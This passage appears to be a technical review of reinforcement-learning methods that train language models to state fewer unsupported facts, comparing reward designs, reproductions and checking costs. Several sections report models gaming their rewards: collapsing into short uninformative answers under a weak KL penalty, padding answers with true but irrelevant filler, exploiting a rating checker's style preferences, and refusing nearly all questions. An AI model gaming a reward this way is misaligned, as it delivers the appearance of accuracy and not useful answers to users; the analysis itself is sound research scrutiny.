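Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on prompts that called for checkable facts, taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. For comparison, they also trained the same models with DPO and with VeriScore as the reward. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 judges answers to everyday instructions, with a correction for length.

| Model and training | Hallucination rate, long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval |
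|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 |
| DPO | 58.7 | 68.5 | 39.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 |

For the larger model, both factual rewards removed about the same share of errors from long answers. The binary reward's three-point lead comes from biographies (45.8% against 51.7%), as the two rewards tied on the other set of questions. The lead is much larger for short answers and on AlpacaEval. Over ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming, the larger model's average rose from 61.6 to 62.2 with the binary reward and fell to 59.6 with VeriScore.

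In the biographies, the gain came from dropping unsupported claims. Before training, Qwen3-8B made an average of 30.0 claims per biography, of which 8.8 were correct. After training, it made 13.6, of which 8.6 were correct. Unsupported claims fell by about 16 while correct ones fell by only 0.2, so the model was far more selective than if it had simply written less. In an answer about American states named after royalty, the trained model dropped false statements about Connecticut and Rhode Island and added relevant examples.

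The average biography still contained five unsupported claims. If the reward had required support for every claim, as the paper's definition does, hardly any of these biographies would have earned it. Some of the five claims are probably true, and others are probably false, though the training documents didn't show it.

The comparison with VeriScore is less fair than it looks in the table. The description of that baseline does not mention the relevance term that the Meta group had added because rewarding precision alone made answers less helpful. The fall to 42.2 on AlpacaEval therefore reflects a known weakness of the reward without that term, and is little evidence about the complete reward.

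The researchers ended training if a model lost more than 10% on any general test, and they stopped the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps instead of 2,000 for this reason. But the VeriScore model they report had lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so they can't have applied the rule strictly. The binary reward showed no damage on the general tests, but this is a little less impressive because the same tests helped decide when to stop training.

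### Learning to say "I don't know"

In a short answer, the model can't drop some claims and keep the rest. It can only be right, be wrong, or decline to answer. Declining contradicts no document, so the binary reward gives it 1, the same as a right answer. An ordinary reward for matching a stored answer gives it 0, so guessing is never worse than declining.

If the policy's best guess has a chance $q$ of being right, and the checker is perfect, guessing earns $q$ on average and abstaining earns 1, so the model would maximize its expected reward by declining every question, even those it gets right 99% of the time. The model still answers questions, and the way GRPO computes advantages may explain why. When the model reliably gets a question right, all eight of its samples pass, so none has an advantage over the others and training doesn't push the model away from answering. When it doesn't,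 most samples are wrong. If the only passing sample is an "I don't know", its advantage is about +2.65, against −0.38 for each of the seven wrong guesses. Training therefore reinforces abstention mostly where the model was already failing, provided that the starting model sometimes abstains, which Qwen3 does, though rarely.

Chen and colleagues tested this on PopQA, which asks for facts about well-known and obscure people and things, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science. They told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The results for Qwen3-8B are below (the shares of right answers, and of abstentions before training, follow by arithmetic from the published error rates and accuracies):

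| Test | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | "I don't know" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| PopQA, after | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 |
| GPQA, before | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPQA, after | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 |

On PopQA, the model avoided about 18 wrong answers for each right answer it gave up. On GPQA it avoided only about five, perhaps because a model that is right half of the time has a harder job telling its good guesses from its bad ones. Even there, the trade is worth making for anyone who minds a wrong answer at least a fifth as much as they value a right one. (The original abstract describes these results as 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers. Those are percentage points. The relative reductions are larger, about 62% and 43%.)

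The model seems to keep its knowledge after training. When the researchers told it to make its best guess, accuracy was 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, slightly above the figures before training. Training did change when the model chooses to answer. The test for this included a request to admit uncertainty, so it doesn't measure how often the model would abstain without being asked, although the trained models also admitted gaps in their knowledge in long answers.

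Amatya and colleagues describe two other designs that reward abstention, KnowRL and FAITH, both of which score short answers. KnowRL gives +1 for not attempting an answer and −1 for an incorrect one, while FAITH rewards appropriate refusals. One could also give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A guess with probability $q$ of being right would then earn $q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$ on average, so guessing would score better than abstaining whenever the model is more likely right than wrong. This puts the threshold in the reward, where a developer can see and change it. In the binary scheme, the point at which the model abstains depends on the KL penalty, the starting model and the length of training.

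### When the KL penalty is too weak

In one of the paper's experiments, the outcome depended on the KL weight. At 0.001, the policy collapsed into brief, uninformative answers, which almost never contradict anything, and its AlpacaEval score fell. At 0.003, it stayed accurate and useful.

The paper doesn't name the model used for this experiment, but it was almost certainly Qwen3-4B. The main runs used a weight of 0.003 for Qwen3-4B and 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, whose AlpacaEval score barely fell. The 0.001 weight that was safe for Qwen3-8B therefore seems to have ruined Qwen3-4B, so anyone using this reward on a new model would have to find a safe weight for it.

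The formula for the ideal policy doesn't predict the collapse. It multiplies the odds of a passing answer by $e^{1000}$ at the lower penalty weight and by about $e^{333}$ at the higher one, both so large that the two ideal policies are practically the same. The difference must come from how training approaches those policies. A plausible explanation is that a habit of saying little spreads faster than knowledge of a particular lighthouse's history, because it helps on every prompt rather than just one, and that a stronger penalty would hold this habit back.

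In the experiment with the weak penalty, the policy could cheat the binary reward by giving short answers. This contradicts the summary for general readers on the ICML page, which says that "Models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers". The evidence supports the narrower claim that a policy can't cheat by adding true but irrelevant material.

### Three rewards that did worse

Unlike VeriScore, the binary reward is all-or-nothing, penalises only contradictions, and scores the answer as a whole. Chen and colleagues tried three rewards that each kept some of these features, and all three lowered the quality of the answers.

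One all-or-nothing reward still counted claims, giving 1 if VeriScore reached 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The researchers found that it stayed sensitive to the style of the output. It may also reward padding. An answer with four supported claims out of ten fails, but adding two true platitudes makes it six out of twelve, so it passes with all six unsupported claims still in it.

Another reward was the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict. It was meant to reduce noise from bad searches, because when every retrieved document is irrelevant, no claim is contradicted and all answers score the same. But adding true claims to an answer makes each error count for less. One contradicted claim in five gives 0.80, and one in twenty gives 0.95. As a result, the policy learned to produce true statements of little relevance.

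For the last reward, the same checker read the whole answer but rated it from 0 to 10 instead of giving a verdict. Its instructions were nearly the same as for the binary reward. The checker rated some styles of answer higher than others, and the policy learned to exploit this.

These results support the researchers' view that the verdict has to be binary and cover the whole answer. But they come from single runs on small models. The weight of the KL penalty can determine whether the binary reward works, so a different weight might have made one of the other rewards work too.

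### Another team trains with both rewards

*Only Say What You Know* (May 2026), by researchers at Peking University and Microsoft Research Asia, has the best available comparison of the two approaches. The researchers trained five open models with the continuous VeriScore reward and with the binary one. Their continuous reward included the terms for detail and relevance that the Washington baseline seems to have lacked. Both rewards served as baselines for the researchers' own method, which uses search to prepare training examples instead of to give a reward.

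In that method, the model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and VeriScore checks each step of the reasoning against search results. Each step gets a label such as "reliable" or "unreliable". GPT-5 then rewrites the answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps. In a sample of 1,000, this raised the answers' average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model then learns by imitation to write the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer. In a second stage, smaller models learn from a larger one already trained this way.

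The paper justifies the labels with a simple rule. If a right claim is worth $u_1$ and a wrong one costs $u_2$, a claim belongs in the answer when its chance of being right is at least

$$\tau = \frac{u_2}{u_1 + u_2}$$

When claims are scored separately and a wrong claim subtracts three times what a right one adds, the model should include only claims that are more than 75% likely to be right. The answer about Harrow Point should then give the year and the granite. If a wrong claim subtracts only as much as a right one adds, the threshold is 50%, and the answer should include Thomas Vane too. Under the binary reward, one wrong claim loses the reward for the whole answer, including the claims that are right.

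The results are averages over five sets of questions that call for long answers:

| Model and training | F1@K | Precision (%) | Recall at K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 60.2 | 79.4 |
| VeriScore reward | 65.2 | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| Binary reward | 65.8 | 62.7 | 76.2 |
| Own method, first stage | 69.1 | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Own method, both stages | 70.6 | 69.7 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 62.9 | 67.7 |
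| VeriScore reward | 68.0 | 63.0 | 80.6 |
| Binary reward | 68.1 | 62.6 | 81.0 |
| Own method, first stage | 71.8 | 70.4 | 79.0 |

The binary reward and the fuller version of the continuous reward perform about equally well, ending within 0.7 points of F1@K of each other on all five models. Neither improves precision much. With the binary reward, precision changed by between −1.8 and +2.4 points, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B did improve under both rewards, but by making more supported claims, which is strange for the binary reward because it gives no credit for detail. The gain is almost the same with and without a detail term, so it may have little to do with either reward. The team first had to teach the Llama models to reason before answering, which could be part of the explanation.

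F1@K penalizes methods that shorten answers, so somewhat disappointing F1@K results were to be expected from the binary reward. Precision doesn't have this bias, yet the two papers' precision results are hard to reconcile. Both tested Qwen3-8B on biographies. In the Washington paper, the binary reward raised precision from 23.8% to 54.2%. In *Only Say What You Know*, precision went from 30.7% to 29.6% and recall hardly moved, so the model doesn't seem to have learned to leave things out at all. The papers used different checkers and evidence, but it would be surprising if that alone could hide a gain of 30 points.

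A run with a strong KL penalty or few steps would look much like this. The description of the baselines gives the formulas for both rewards but not the KL weight or the number of steps, and the team had more reason to tune its own method than its rivals'. The rerun may therefore be at fault. The original result may also depend on settings that are hard to find, which is plausible given the collapse under a slightly weaker penalty.

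## Do the reported gains hold up outside the papers that claim them?

The two conflicting results for the binary reward come from teams that were each arguing for their own method. In October 2026 Amatya and colleagues, who did not include a method of their own, published the first independent reproduction of five existing methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the Meta method, which they call FactGRPO. No model or test set is common to all five original papers, so nobody could compare the gains directly. The researchers first repeated each method in its original setup, then used each one to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on one benchmark.

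FLAME, FactAlign and the Meta method score claims against retrieved evidence, while the other two use different rewards. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a short answer 2 points if it is right, 1 if the model declines, and −1 if it is wrong. It then adds the share of chain-of-thought statements supported by a stored collection of knowledge. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples six answers to each question and uses their correctness and consistency to estimate whether the model knows the answer. The policy receives this estimate with the question, and its reward combines a match with the stored answer and a value for the estimated state.

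Neither KnowRL nor FAITH uses web search in its reward. KnowRL's reward relies mainly on reference answers, and FAITH's on reference answers and estimates of what the model knows, so their results are only indirect evidence on whether a grader should look things up. FAITH uses Wikipedia only in a separate model that corrects finished answers.

### Each method in its own setup

None of the five reproduced in full:

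| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, precision on biographies, compared with ordinary preference training | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME, win rate against ordinary preference training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained, F1@100 | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL, released model, share right of the questions it answers | 1.92% → 4.56% | 2.00% → 5.71% |
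| Meta method, precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| Meta method, precision on everyday factual requests | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| FAITH without its corrector, precision | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME's full 70-billion-parameter models. Factuality training again gave more precise biographies than ordinary preference training, but by only about half the published margin. The claim that factuality training doesn't reduce helpfulness failed, since a judge preferred the model's answers in well under half of the comparisons. But the original reward models were never public and OpenAI had retired the original judge, so the researchers used substitutes for both and can't say what caused the drop.

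FactAlign has the most encouraging result, which is not in the table. Huang and Chen released their trained Llama-3 8B model, and Amatya and colleagues compared it with the original Llama on 190 prompts. Precision rose 5.5 points, from 67.5% to 73.0%, close to the published gain of 6.6 points. The trained model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones, and F1@100 improved whether the evidence came from web search or Wikipedia.

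Their own FactAlign training run, on the smaller Gemma-2B, made the model slightly worse. They had left out the general preference data that Huang and Chen mixed in with the fact-checked answers. The original paper also reports a run without this data, and the gain vanished there too (F1@100 went from 61.7 to 61.3). The failed run is therefore consistent with the paper, but it is unclear how much the fact-checked labels contributed to the published 24.8-point gain, because without the other data they seem to have produced none of it on this model.

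The Meta rerun took 400 training steps, compared with roughly 3,700 in the original, and trained a small adapter (a set of added weights) instead of the whole model. The average reward rose by only 0.014, while single batches varied by up to 0.9. Precision rose slightly and the number of supported claims fell, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported large gains in both. Before evaluating the run, Amatya and colleagues had predicted a gain far below the published one. They describe the run, fairly, as a test of a tenth of the training budget.

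### Declining to answer, and how to score it

In the KnowRL row, the released model was nearly three times as accurate as the starting model on the questions each answered, but it got fewer right in total. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, the starting model answered 449 and got nine right. The KnowRL model declined 93% of the questions, answered the other 35 and got two right.

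The original paper shows the same pattern in a milder form. (Its main table gives 2.09% and 2.81% for this measure, not the figures that Amatya and colleagues quote, perhaps because the two sets come from different versions.) Ren and colleagues tested two models on 300 SimpleQA questions and report that one model's wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while its refusals rose by almost the same amount, from 20.3% to 40.7%. That model therefore got five questions right both before and after training. The other model got seven right before training and six after.

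This is still an improvement of a kind. A model that gets 2% of such questions right should decline nearly all of them, and anyone who asks it for a date is better off with "I don't know". But the higher "accuracy" could easily mislead a reader into thinking the model has become better informed.

How often it declines turns out to depend on fragile settings. If the policy has a chance $p$ of being right, an attempt earns on average

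$$2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1$$

from the correctness term, and declining earns 1. Declining is therefore better whenever $p$ is below two thirds, a threshold that a small model rarely reaches on obscure facts. Four of the five KnowRL training runs ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of the time. Two of these used the settings in the released code, where the learning rate is ten times the one in the paper. The fifth run used the paper's settings and its preliminary stage of supervised training, and refusals stayed near 0.2%. That stage had already cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7% in an earlier run. That left GRPO few refusals to reinforce, which may be part of the reason, though the same preliminary stage didn't prevent the collapse at the higher learning rate.

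FAITH, by contrast, almost never refused, although it estimated that 17% to 56% of the questions, depending on the dataset, were outside the model's knowledge. Amatya and colleagues describe its reward as crediting appropriate refusals, but the published formula doesn't obviously do so. The value for the model's estimated knowledge state depends only on the question, so it adds the same amount to every answer and can't favor one over another. "I don't know" also doesn't match any stored answer, unless the data list a refusal as the correct one.

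Most of FAITH's published gain has little to do with the reward. The full system improved precision by about ten points on average, compared with 1.2 points for the version without the Wikipedia-based corrector. The researchers could not rebuild the corrector because its training data were unavailable when they ran the experiment.

### All five on one model

For the shared test, Amatya and colleagues trained each method as a small adapter on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 1,000 SimpleQA questions, all 817 from TruthfulQA, and two sets of prompts for long answers, which VeriScore checked against web search. They also had a language model mark whether each claim was relevant to the prompt, so that they could compute F1@K from relevant supported claims only. The table gives results for both short-answer tests and for biographies (the wrong answers follow by arithmetic from the published accuracy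 and abstention):

| Model | SimpleQA right (%) | SimpleQA wrong (%) | TruthfulQA right (%) | Precision (%) | F1@20, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 15.4 | 41.6 | 35.1 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 11.7 | 42.4 | 33.8 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 15.5 | 43.5 | 34.3 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 14.6 | 40.3 | 28.1 | 0.291 |
| Meta method | 5.2 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 34.2 | 0.342 |
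| FAITH | 4.9 | 95.1 | 17.0 | 37.4 | 0.036 |

No method substantially beat the untrained model. FAITH leads in precision because its answers average only three words and 0.6 claims, and their brevity also gives it a low F1@20. The only other significant improvement is the Meta method's gain of 0.017 in relevance-filtered F1@20.

Even that gain depended on the choice of $K$, which the researchers had set to the median number of claims in an earlier pool of answers. Adding the new Meta run to the pool moved the median from 20 to 23, and with $K = 23$ the gain was no longer significant. The gain may also not have come from the reward. Before relevance filtering, the biographies' score rose from 0.370 for the untrained model to 0.394 after the supervised warm-up, then fell to 0.383 after reinforcement learning.

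The warm-up also explains why short answers got worse. Wrong answers on SimpleQA more than tripled because the model stopped declining most of the questions, and TruthfulQA accuracy fell by 18 points. Both changes appeared before reinforcement learning began. Chen and colleagues trained and tested their model on questions that call for long answers, so short questions are a harsh test, but users of a finished model would ask both kinds.

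FLAME did slightly better than the researchers' summary suggests. It gave 37 fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA and two fewer right ones. That is a small but worthwhile tradeoff by the standard we applied earlier to the binary reward, which was that abstaining is better than making an error.

About two fifths of the long answers from each method that wrote at length contained true but irrelevant claims, which Amatya and colleagues call filler. For example, when the model from one of the Meta runs was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward, which requires at least 13 claims.

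The example fits the earlier calculation that the reward favors filler, but it doesn't show whether training increased filler. The untrained model produced about 1.4 filler claims (supported but irrelevant) per biography, and the model trained with the Meta method produced 1.1. On everyday factual requests, they produced 4.0 and 4.4. The rerun had barely raised its reward, so an exploit had little time to develop. The ablations by Chen and colleagues remain the better evidence that a policy learns to pad its answers.

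Most models in the comparison have the same problem, with little sign that they learned to raise the reward they were trained on. Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward. Only the FactAlign and Meta rewards gave the highest scores to the models trained on them, and the Meta reward did so only because all the other models failed its layout check. FLAME's reward ranked the untrained model above FLAME. A reward can hardly improve a model that hasn't learned to raise it, so these runs are better evidence of how easily the training fails than of what a fully optimised reward would do.

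### How much the checker decides

Some of the disagreement between papers comes from how they measure accuracy. Chen and colleagues gave the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a precision of 25.9% on biographies, while Amatya and colleagues, also using VeriScore, gave it 35.8% in their rerun. In two runs on the same answers, VeriScore extracted an identical list of claims for fewer than half of them. On one set of biographies, raising $K$ from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1@K from 0.442 to 0.331 for the same answers. Switching to a different judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades.

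The evidence source affects measured precision more than any of the five methods does. Amatya and colleagues checked the biography claims a second time, using the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search. Precision fell by about 20 points for every method that trained models to write long responses, and from 35.1% to 14.0% for the untrained model. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, and nearly all the claims it supported were also supported by web search.

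The lower figure isn't a better estimate of the truth, because a short article leaves out a lot and the checker saw only passages from it. The change in ranking is more troubling, because it means the choice between two reasonable sources determines which model looks more precise. The Meta method was slightly less precise than the untrained model when checked against web search, but significantly more precise when checked against Wikipedia.

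Two of the researchers also audited VeriScore by hand. They labelled 300 claims independently, without seeing its verdicts, and agreed on 78% of the claims that both had labelled for web support. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The other 35% of the rejected claims did have support in the search results.

Of 100 biography claims by the untrained model, VeriScore accepts about 35 and rejects 65. If the audit's rates apply, 34 of the accepted claims and 23 of the rejected ones have support, so the real precision is roughly 57% rather than 35%. The audit's rates come from claims on which two people agreed, which are probably the easier ones. In training, such a checker would rarely reward an unsupported claim, but it would often punish a supported one.

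The 97% measures only whether VeriScore reads its sources correctly. The annotators were told to judge each claim from the retrieved evidence alone, without using their own knowledge or searching further, so they, like VeriScore, would miss an error in a source, such as the leaflet's date for Harrow Point.

The audit found a similar imbalance in the relevance labels. The language model was right about 99% of the claims it kept as relevant but only 55% of those it removed. The automatic counts of filler are therefore probably too high.

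### How far the negative results reach

The shared benchmark was sensitive enough to detect a gain of the size that the Meta paper reports (its threshold was a difference of 0.017 in F1@20), but the runs produced no such gain. It is harder to say whether this counts against the methods, because Amatya and colleagues trained each one only once, with small adapters and smaller budgets than the original papers used. FLAME was at a further disadvantage because it was trained on answers from the older Llama-2 70B, whereas its central idea is to train on the model's own answers to factual questions.

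The original groups' released models and the full-size retraining of FLAME did better than the short runs. FactAlign's released model kept most of its published gain in precision, and FLAME kept part of its own. This suggests that some of the failures come from too little training. But a method that works only with the full amount of training and the exact recipe is of limited use to others, especially when the code and the paper disagree about the recipe, as they do for KnowRL.

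The study did not include the binary reward, so the best results in this field still have no dedicated reproduction. The closest is still the baseline in *Only Say What You Know*. Two teams have now trained with rewards of this kind without getting the large precision gains that the original papers report. Both may have trained too lightly, but the burden of proof has shifted towards those who claim that the gains are robust.

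Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five original groups about discrepancies between the papers and the released material. Only the FAITH group had replied by the time of writing. It supplied the missing data for the corrector and confirmed that one configuration file was lost. Testing the Meta group's own trained model on the shared benchmark would settle more than another short rerun.

### What developers disclose

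Large developers can run this training at full scale, and OpenAI has built graders for it. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two that can search the web. The first checks answers to typical ChatGPT prompts for major and minor factual errors, and produced the error rates for live traffic given at the start. People who assessed the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time, close to the 78% agreement between the two annotators in the VeriScore audit. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did, but it gives no count.

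The second grader, used for public test questions, works much like the checkers described earlier. OpenAI's o3 model lists the factual claims relevant to the prompt, leaving out filler. Other instances of o3 then check the claims in batches of ten by browsing the web, and mark each one true, false or unsure.

The card presents both graders as evaluation tools and doesn't say that either supplied a reward. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 to browse effectively. It also says it worked to reduce hallucinations when the model relies on memory, but doesn't explain how. For sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users, OpenAI says it scored the model's responses and used the score as a reward in training. This difference is only weak evidence that the factual graders weren't used the same way, because a system card is not a full account of training.

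The news site Aigazine reports that OpenAI again used a grader with web access to test GPT-5.2. Aigazine lists an error rate of 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, compared with 4.5% in that model's original system card. The two tests evidently differ, so comparing error rates across cards doesn't show a trend.

For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model and measured whether Astra made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the section on hallucinations, OpenAI doesn't say who or what judged the answers, whether the judge could search, or whether any factual check entered the reward. OpenAI mentions elsewhere in the card that it improved grading during reinforcement learning as part of its alignment work, but gives no detail about facts.

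The material on Anthropic and Google also concerns finished models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party guide to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests of factual recall. On one of them, SimpleQA Verified, the model got 70.2% right. That test comes with stored answers, so the grader doesn't need to search for them.

Cheng and colleagues checked some of the automated judges in Google's FACTS suite against people. The judge for image questions, which works from facts that people wrote in advance, caught 78.3% of the contradictions that human annotators had marked. When it reported a contradiction, the annotators agreed 63.4% of the time. A reward built on that judge would miss about a fifth of the contradictions and penalise many sound statements. The FACTS paper doesn't propose this use or discuss how Google trains Gemini.

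None of these documents covers the training of Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so we can't tell from them whether Anthropic or Google rewards its models for passing a check against the web. The documents show that OpenAI uses web-connected graders in evaluation, but not whether it also uses them to reward models in training.

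## What does checking cost?

The independent reruns were short, and a full-length run is expensive partly because every answer needs a check. Developers pay for model calls and searches for each answer, and the checking models need hardware. Waiting for scores delays training, and human checks take up the time of people who can judge evidence. A developer can often reduce one of these burdens only by increasing another.

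### The bill for 16,000 answers

The reinforcement learning run by Chen and colleagues at Meta makes a convenient example, with about 4,000 questions and four answers to each. The table applies published figures to its 16,000 answers, as if someone checked them one after another:

| Checker and date of the figure | Money per answer | Time per answer | Money for 16,000 | Hours for 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
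| Freelancers, 2023 | $4.00 | – | $64,000 | – |
| SAFE, 2024 | $0.19 | – | $3,040 | – |
| SAFE, measured again in 2025 | $0.49 | 28.7 min | $7,900 | 7,650 |
| Original VeriScore | – | 2 min | – | 533 |
| Meta's parallel VeriScore | – | under 5 s | – | under 22 |

The first price is what Min and colleagues paid to have people check a short biography, and the second is Google DeepMind's own figure for SAFE. Zhao and colleagues later measured SAFE's cost at more than twice that figure. A checker's cost can change with the length of the answers, the underlying model and the number of searches.

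A run of 16,000 answers is also small. The University of Washington group's typical run scored about 256,000 answers, and checking that many would cost nearly $49,000 at SAFE's 2024 price and just over $1 million by hand.

The revised version of *SAGE* (2025), a checker for short answers, gives a more recent price of about $0.0043 per check. This covers ten model calls and three searches, at April 2026 list prices for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the search service Serper. Each search therefore costs at most about $0.0014.

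This lets us recalculate the cost of VeriScore. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Baidu counted an average of 33 searches per long answer, with about 336,000 tokens (word fragments) of model input and 3,400 of output. Suppose a small model costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. The model would then cost about five cents per answer and the searches at most another five, or no more than $1,600 for the whole run. Checking each of 30 claims separately with *SAGE* would cost about 13 cents per answer.

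SAFE's figure of 19 cents is still roughly right for a long answer if the checker uses a small model. The choice of model now affects the cost more than the age of that figure does. With a model priced at $3 per million input tokens, the input alone would cost a dollar per answer, or $16,000 for the run.

### Delay and hardware

For online training, delay can be a bigger problem than money. The Baidu researchers timed a training step with 64 questions and eight answers to each. Generating the 512 answers took 35 seconds, and updating the model and other work took another 50. Checking the answers with FActScore took 1,056 seconds, so the run spent 93% of its time waiting for scores. If a run mixes factual questions with mathematics, the slow checks also delay training on the mathematics.

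Chen and colleagues at Meta attacked the delay by running the parts of VeriScore in parallel. The original goes through an answer largely in sequence. Their version sends all the sentences to the extraction model together, then all the claims to the verification model, and it starts new searches without waiting for earlier ones to return. The average time fell from two minutes to less than five seconds. For 16,000 answers in a row, this is the difference between three weeks and less than a day. (A real run checks many answers at once, so neither figure predicts how long training takes.)

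The parallel version still has to extract and check every claim, but it finishes sooner because more machines share the work. Meta ran eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B on 32 H100s, Nvidia processors built for data centres, to extract and verify claims. Another 32 H100s trained the policy and eight more generated its answers, so checking used 44% of the processors.

This hardware costs money even if the checking model is free to download. At five seconds per answer, 32 processors would spend about 710 processor-hours on the 16,000 answers. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per processor-hour, that is about $1,800, plus up to $750 for some 520,000 searches. The total is not far below SAFE's $3,040. The actual cost could be lower, because the pool can check several answers at once, or higher, because the processors must also be rented while the policy is writing.

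Search can be fast. A *SAGE* check took about 27 seconds. Its three searches took only three seconds, while its ten model calls, made one after another, took 23. But a search service may limit how many requests it accepts, which the Baidu researchers count among the main obstacles to using FActScore as a live reward.

### Human time

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind asked online workers to research single sentences from Gemini's answers and rate their accuracy. In the first round, the workers produced 25.2 ratings per hour. At that rate, an answer with 20 sentences, each rated by five people, needs 100 ratings, or about four hours of work.

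Checking may take even longer than that. In three later rounds the rates were 14.2, 14.8 and 13.0 per hour, so the same answer would take seven or eight hours. The pace may have been slower because two of those rounds used only sentences on which an AI rater had been less confident, and because most of the workers also had material from the AI to read.

At these rates, the earlier price of $4 looks low. One person working at the first-round speed needs 48 minutes to check 20 sentences, so $4 would pay about $5 an hour. Min and colleagues' freelancers had an easier job because they didn't have to search the web. If five workers each research every sentence at $15 an hour, an answer costs about $60. Checking all 16,000 answers would then cost about $950,000 and take 63,000 hours, or about 32 working years. The workers in Jain and colleagues' study had passed a test of general competence, not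 of fact-checking, and specialists in medicine or law would cost more.

It makes more sense to use people's time to build a checker than to have them check every answer. At ten minutes each, the 21,500 comparisons used to train WebGPT's reward model take about 3,600 hours, and the trained model can then score any number of answers.

People can also check only the sentences on which an AI rater is least confident. Jain and colleagues selected 280 of 1,918 sentences this way. At that rate, about three sentences in a 20-sentence answer would need human ratings, which takes five people about an hour in total at the slower pace. But this method requires more computing, because the researchers measured confidence by running the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and counting how often the runs agreed. A 20-sentence answer therefore requires 1,000 runs. This seems practical for testing a finished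 model or preparing data for a checker, but hardly for every answer in a training run.

### Fetching the documents beforehand

Checking costs less when the checker reuses stored search results. For their binary reward, Chen and colleagues at Washington stored up to ten web pages per prompt before training, and the checker picked passages from them by matching keywords. If each prompt takes one search, 4,000 prompts need 4,000 searches instead of 520,000, and the search bill falls from as much as $750 to about $6. Training also no longer depends on a search service that may be slow or unavailable, and runs are easier to repeat because the stored pages don't change.

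The drawback is that the pages are stored before anyone knows what the policy will claim. The researchers searched with the reference response that came with each prompt, so the stored pages cover the topics in that response. If it gave the year the Harrow Point lighthouse opened and the name of its keeper, the pages probably cover both. But they may not mention a gale that the policy invents 500 training steps later. If they don't, the invented gale goes unpenalised, because this reward penalises only contradictions. Chen and colleagues accept that the store will miss some information but expect it to expose most wrong answers.

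They also dropped every prompt for which they found fewer than three documents. This avoids checking claims against too little evidence, but it probably removes many of the obscure subjects on which models make up the most facts.

### Checking the whole answer in one pass

VeriScore calls a model once for each sentence and once for each claim, while the binary reward needs one call per answer. Chen and colleagues report that, with four copies of Qwen3-32B on eight H100s, the binary reward checks two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time, depending on the length of the answers.

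The single call has less evidence for each claim. It receives eight passages of 512 tokens, about 4,100 tokens in all. In the researchers' own VeriScore baseline, each claim got four passages of 256 tokens, so an answer with 30 claims could draw on up to 30,700 tokens, although some passages would repeat. As answers get longer, the single call has less evidence per claim, and more errors are likely to pass because no passage mentions them. For short answers the loss should be small.

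A single verdict also doesn't count claims, so it can't supply a measure of factual precision or detail.

### A small model trained on earlier verdicts

The Baidu method gathers its evidence once, before training, and runs no searches during training. The starting model writes eight answers to each question, and a larger model checks their claims against a local copy of Wikipedia. From the verdicts, the researchers build a checklist of the most important supported facts for each question, about 11 on average. They also train another model on the verdicts to estimate whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

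During training, a small verifier marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it, or missing from it. The recall part of the reward is

$$R_{recall} = \frac{N_{consistent}}{N_{consistent} + N_{contradictory} + N_{missing}}$$

and the precision part leaves out the missing items. Suppose that the checklist for Harrow Point contains the year 1868, the granite, Thomas Vane and the lamp's retirement in 1954. An answer that gives 1871, granite and Vane scores 2/4 for recall and 2/3 for precision. The truth-estimating model scores every claim in the answer, including those that aren't on the checklist.

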